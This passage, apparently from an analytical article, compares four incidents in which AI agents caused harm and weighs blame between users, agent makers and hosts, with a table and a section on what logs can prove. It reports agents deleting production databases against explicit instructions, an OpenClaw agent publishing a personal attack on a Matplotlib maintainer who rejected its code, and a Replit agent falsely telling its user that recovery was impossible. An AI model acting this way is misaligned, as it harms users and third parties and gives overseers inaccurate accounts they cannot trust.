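Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to the project. Shambaugh closed the request because the project wanted people, not unsupervised agents, to do that work. The agent then published a blog post that named him and accused him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh described the episode on his own blog.

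The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied telling it to attack anyone or reading the post before it appeared. The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality, which included instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down when it was right.

OpenClaw is a general-purpose agent, so using it to contribute code was hardly misuse. The obvious missing safeguard was a requirement that the operator approve anything the agent published. There is no sign that the operator turned such a check off, but they chose to supervise the agent very little. Approval would have prevented the post if the operator had read the draft and cared enough to stop it. The agent had its own accounts for publishing, so it did not exceed its permissions.

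It is debatable whether the agent exceeded its instructions. The operator says nobody asked for a personal attack, but someone who tells an agent never to back down and gives it a blog can expect it to argue in public. OpenClaw's developers could have required approval for public posts by default. The model's maker may share some blame too, but the operator reported switching between models from several companies, so it isn't clear which one wrote the post. The user looks more responsible here than in the other incidents, though this is also the only one in which the victim doesn't know who the user is.

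### The four incidents compared

| Question | PocketOS | Replit | Kiro | Shambaugh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the stated purpose? | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the reported facts | Probably |
| Missing safeguard | Delay on deletion, protected token, outside backup; Cursor's setting unknown | Separate live database, which Replit didn't provide | Narrow access and a second approval | Approval before publishing, apparently never set up |
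| Would it have prevented the harm? | Protecting the token probably would; the others would have limited it | Yes | Probably | Yes, if the operator had read the post |
| Exceeded instructions? | Yes, though the wording of one rule is arguable | Yes, repeatedly | Not known | Disputable |
| Exceeded permissions? | Not at Railway; unknown at Cursor | No | No, according to Amazon | No |
| Foreseeable and cheap for the agent maker to prevent? | Depends on Cursor's setting | Yes | Probably, but Amazon was also the user | Partly |
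| Another supplier? | Railway | None that the parties blamed | None outside Amazon | An unidentified model maker |
| Where the evidence points | Shared between host and user, perhaps with Cursor | Mostly defect | Access set-up, and possibly the agent's judgement | Mostly the operator |

### What logs can settle

The agent's "confession" is the most quoted evidence in the PocketOS case and among the least useful. A language model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation, which needn't match what led to the mistake. Crane nonetheless treats the confession as an admission that the agent broke its rules. In the Replit case, the agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, and he then restored it. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes Replit documentation that described the rollback feature, including for databases. If an agent can be that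 wrong about a feature of its own product, a court shouldn't put much weight on its explanation of why it acted.

A record that software makes automatically as events happen is much better evidence. In the PocketOS case, Cursor's command log might show whether a person approved the deletion, and when. If a person clicked "approve" on the full command, PocketOS would have a weak claim against Cursor. If the log showed that the default protections were on and the command ran anyway, Cursor would have to explain a serious defect. Railway's records could show which type of token PocketOS created, and an old copy of the set-up page would show what warning it gave.

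Logs can also show that an agent didn't cause the damage. In May 2026 a Railway customer complained that the company's agent had wiped a production database. In *The Railway agent wiped my production* (2026), Railway's automated support pointed out that the customer's own screenshots marked the changes as "Discarded", meaning they had never taken effect. The database had apparently crashed for another reason. Railway's reply wasn't neutral, but anyone could check it against the screenshots.

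A record of settings needs to show their history, because a single snapshot can mislead. One Cursor user complained in *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode* that the product kept switching him to Auto-review from the stricter mode he had chosen, and that a command had deleted a database after one such change. Another, in *Run mode not respected*, objected to a pre-ticked box in the approval prompt that turned on Auto-review for anyone who didn't notice it. Nobody has tested these complaints. If they are accurate, a log might record that a user changed the mode when she had only approved one command. To tell whether a user turned a safeguard off or it was off by default, an investigator would need to know when the setting changed, what the user clicked and what the screen showed.

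The documentation can be confusing too. In September, about three months after Auto-review reportedly became the default, Cursor still told users that terminal commands needed their approval by default. It also described the modes that run commands without asking as best-effort guardrails. A user who relied on the statement about approval would have a better case than one who read the "best-effort" description and chose the looser mode anyway.

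The wording of instructions matters most when the user claims the agent disobeyed. Lemkin's warnings were explicit and in writing. PocketOS's rule mentioned git, and the operator's file in the Shambaugh case encouraged stubbornness but did not mention attacks. Only second-hand descriptions of Kiro's task are public. An investigator would want the exact text each agent received, including the maker's hidden instructions, and the order in which it arrived.

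The maker or the host usually holds much of this evidence. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant records, and courts can penalise a party that destroys records after it has begun to expect a dispute. The new European directive includes a presumption against makers that withhold evidence, but it wouldn't help a business like PocketOS. A user who has just lost data should therefore save the conversation, the command history and the settings before reinstalling anything. She should cancel the exposed token at once, but keep a record of its permissions.

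### Who is blaming whom

Everyone who explained these incidents had an interest in the explanation. Amazon had one because it sells Kiro. Cooper's phrase about a rogue customer AI made the deletion sound like the customer's problem, while Abdelwahab's longer account admitted that Railway's design had contributed. Crane had to answer to his own customers, and it was easier to tell them that two large suppliers were to blame than that a token was in the wrong file. The anonymous operator had a strong reason to deny ordering the attack on Shambaugh.

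Statements against a speaker's own interest are more convincing. Masad gained nothing legally by saying that the Replit deletion should have been impossible, and the new database design supports his statement. Abdelwahab's concession about the token set-up is convincing for the same reason. Crane also made a concession when he told ABC News that he had thought PocketOS was protected and that people don't fully understand the risks of these tools.

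An incident can also involve both user error and a defect. PocketOS could have guarded its token better and Railway could have delayed the deletion, and either precaution might have saved the data. A company that proves its customer made a mistake has answered one of the six questions, but it still has to explain why its product let an ordinary mistake do so much damage.

### No ruling yet

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on how an AI agent's user and its maker should divide the loss from an accident like these. *Benavides v. Tesla*, which is under appeal, divided fault between a driver and a car maker. The lawsuits over the Hugging Face intrusion may produce a ruling about agents, but OpenAI both made and ran the agents in that case, so the court may never need to separate the two roles.

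The four incidents are unlikely to lead to court rulings on the line between misuse and defect. Crane said he had contacted lawyers, but PocketOS then got its data back, so it has a much smaller loss to sue over. Lemkin recovered his records, and Replit offered him a refund. Amazon can't sue itself. Shambaugh might have a defamation claim, but he would first have to get a court to make internet companies reveal who ran the agent, and then show that the post contained false statements of fact and not just insults.
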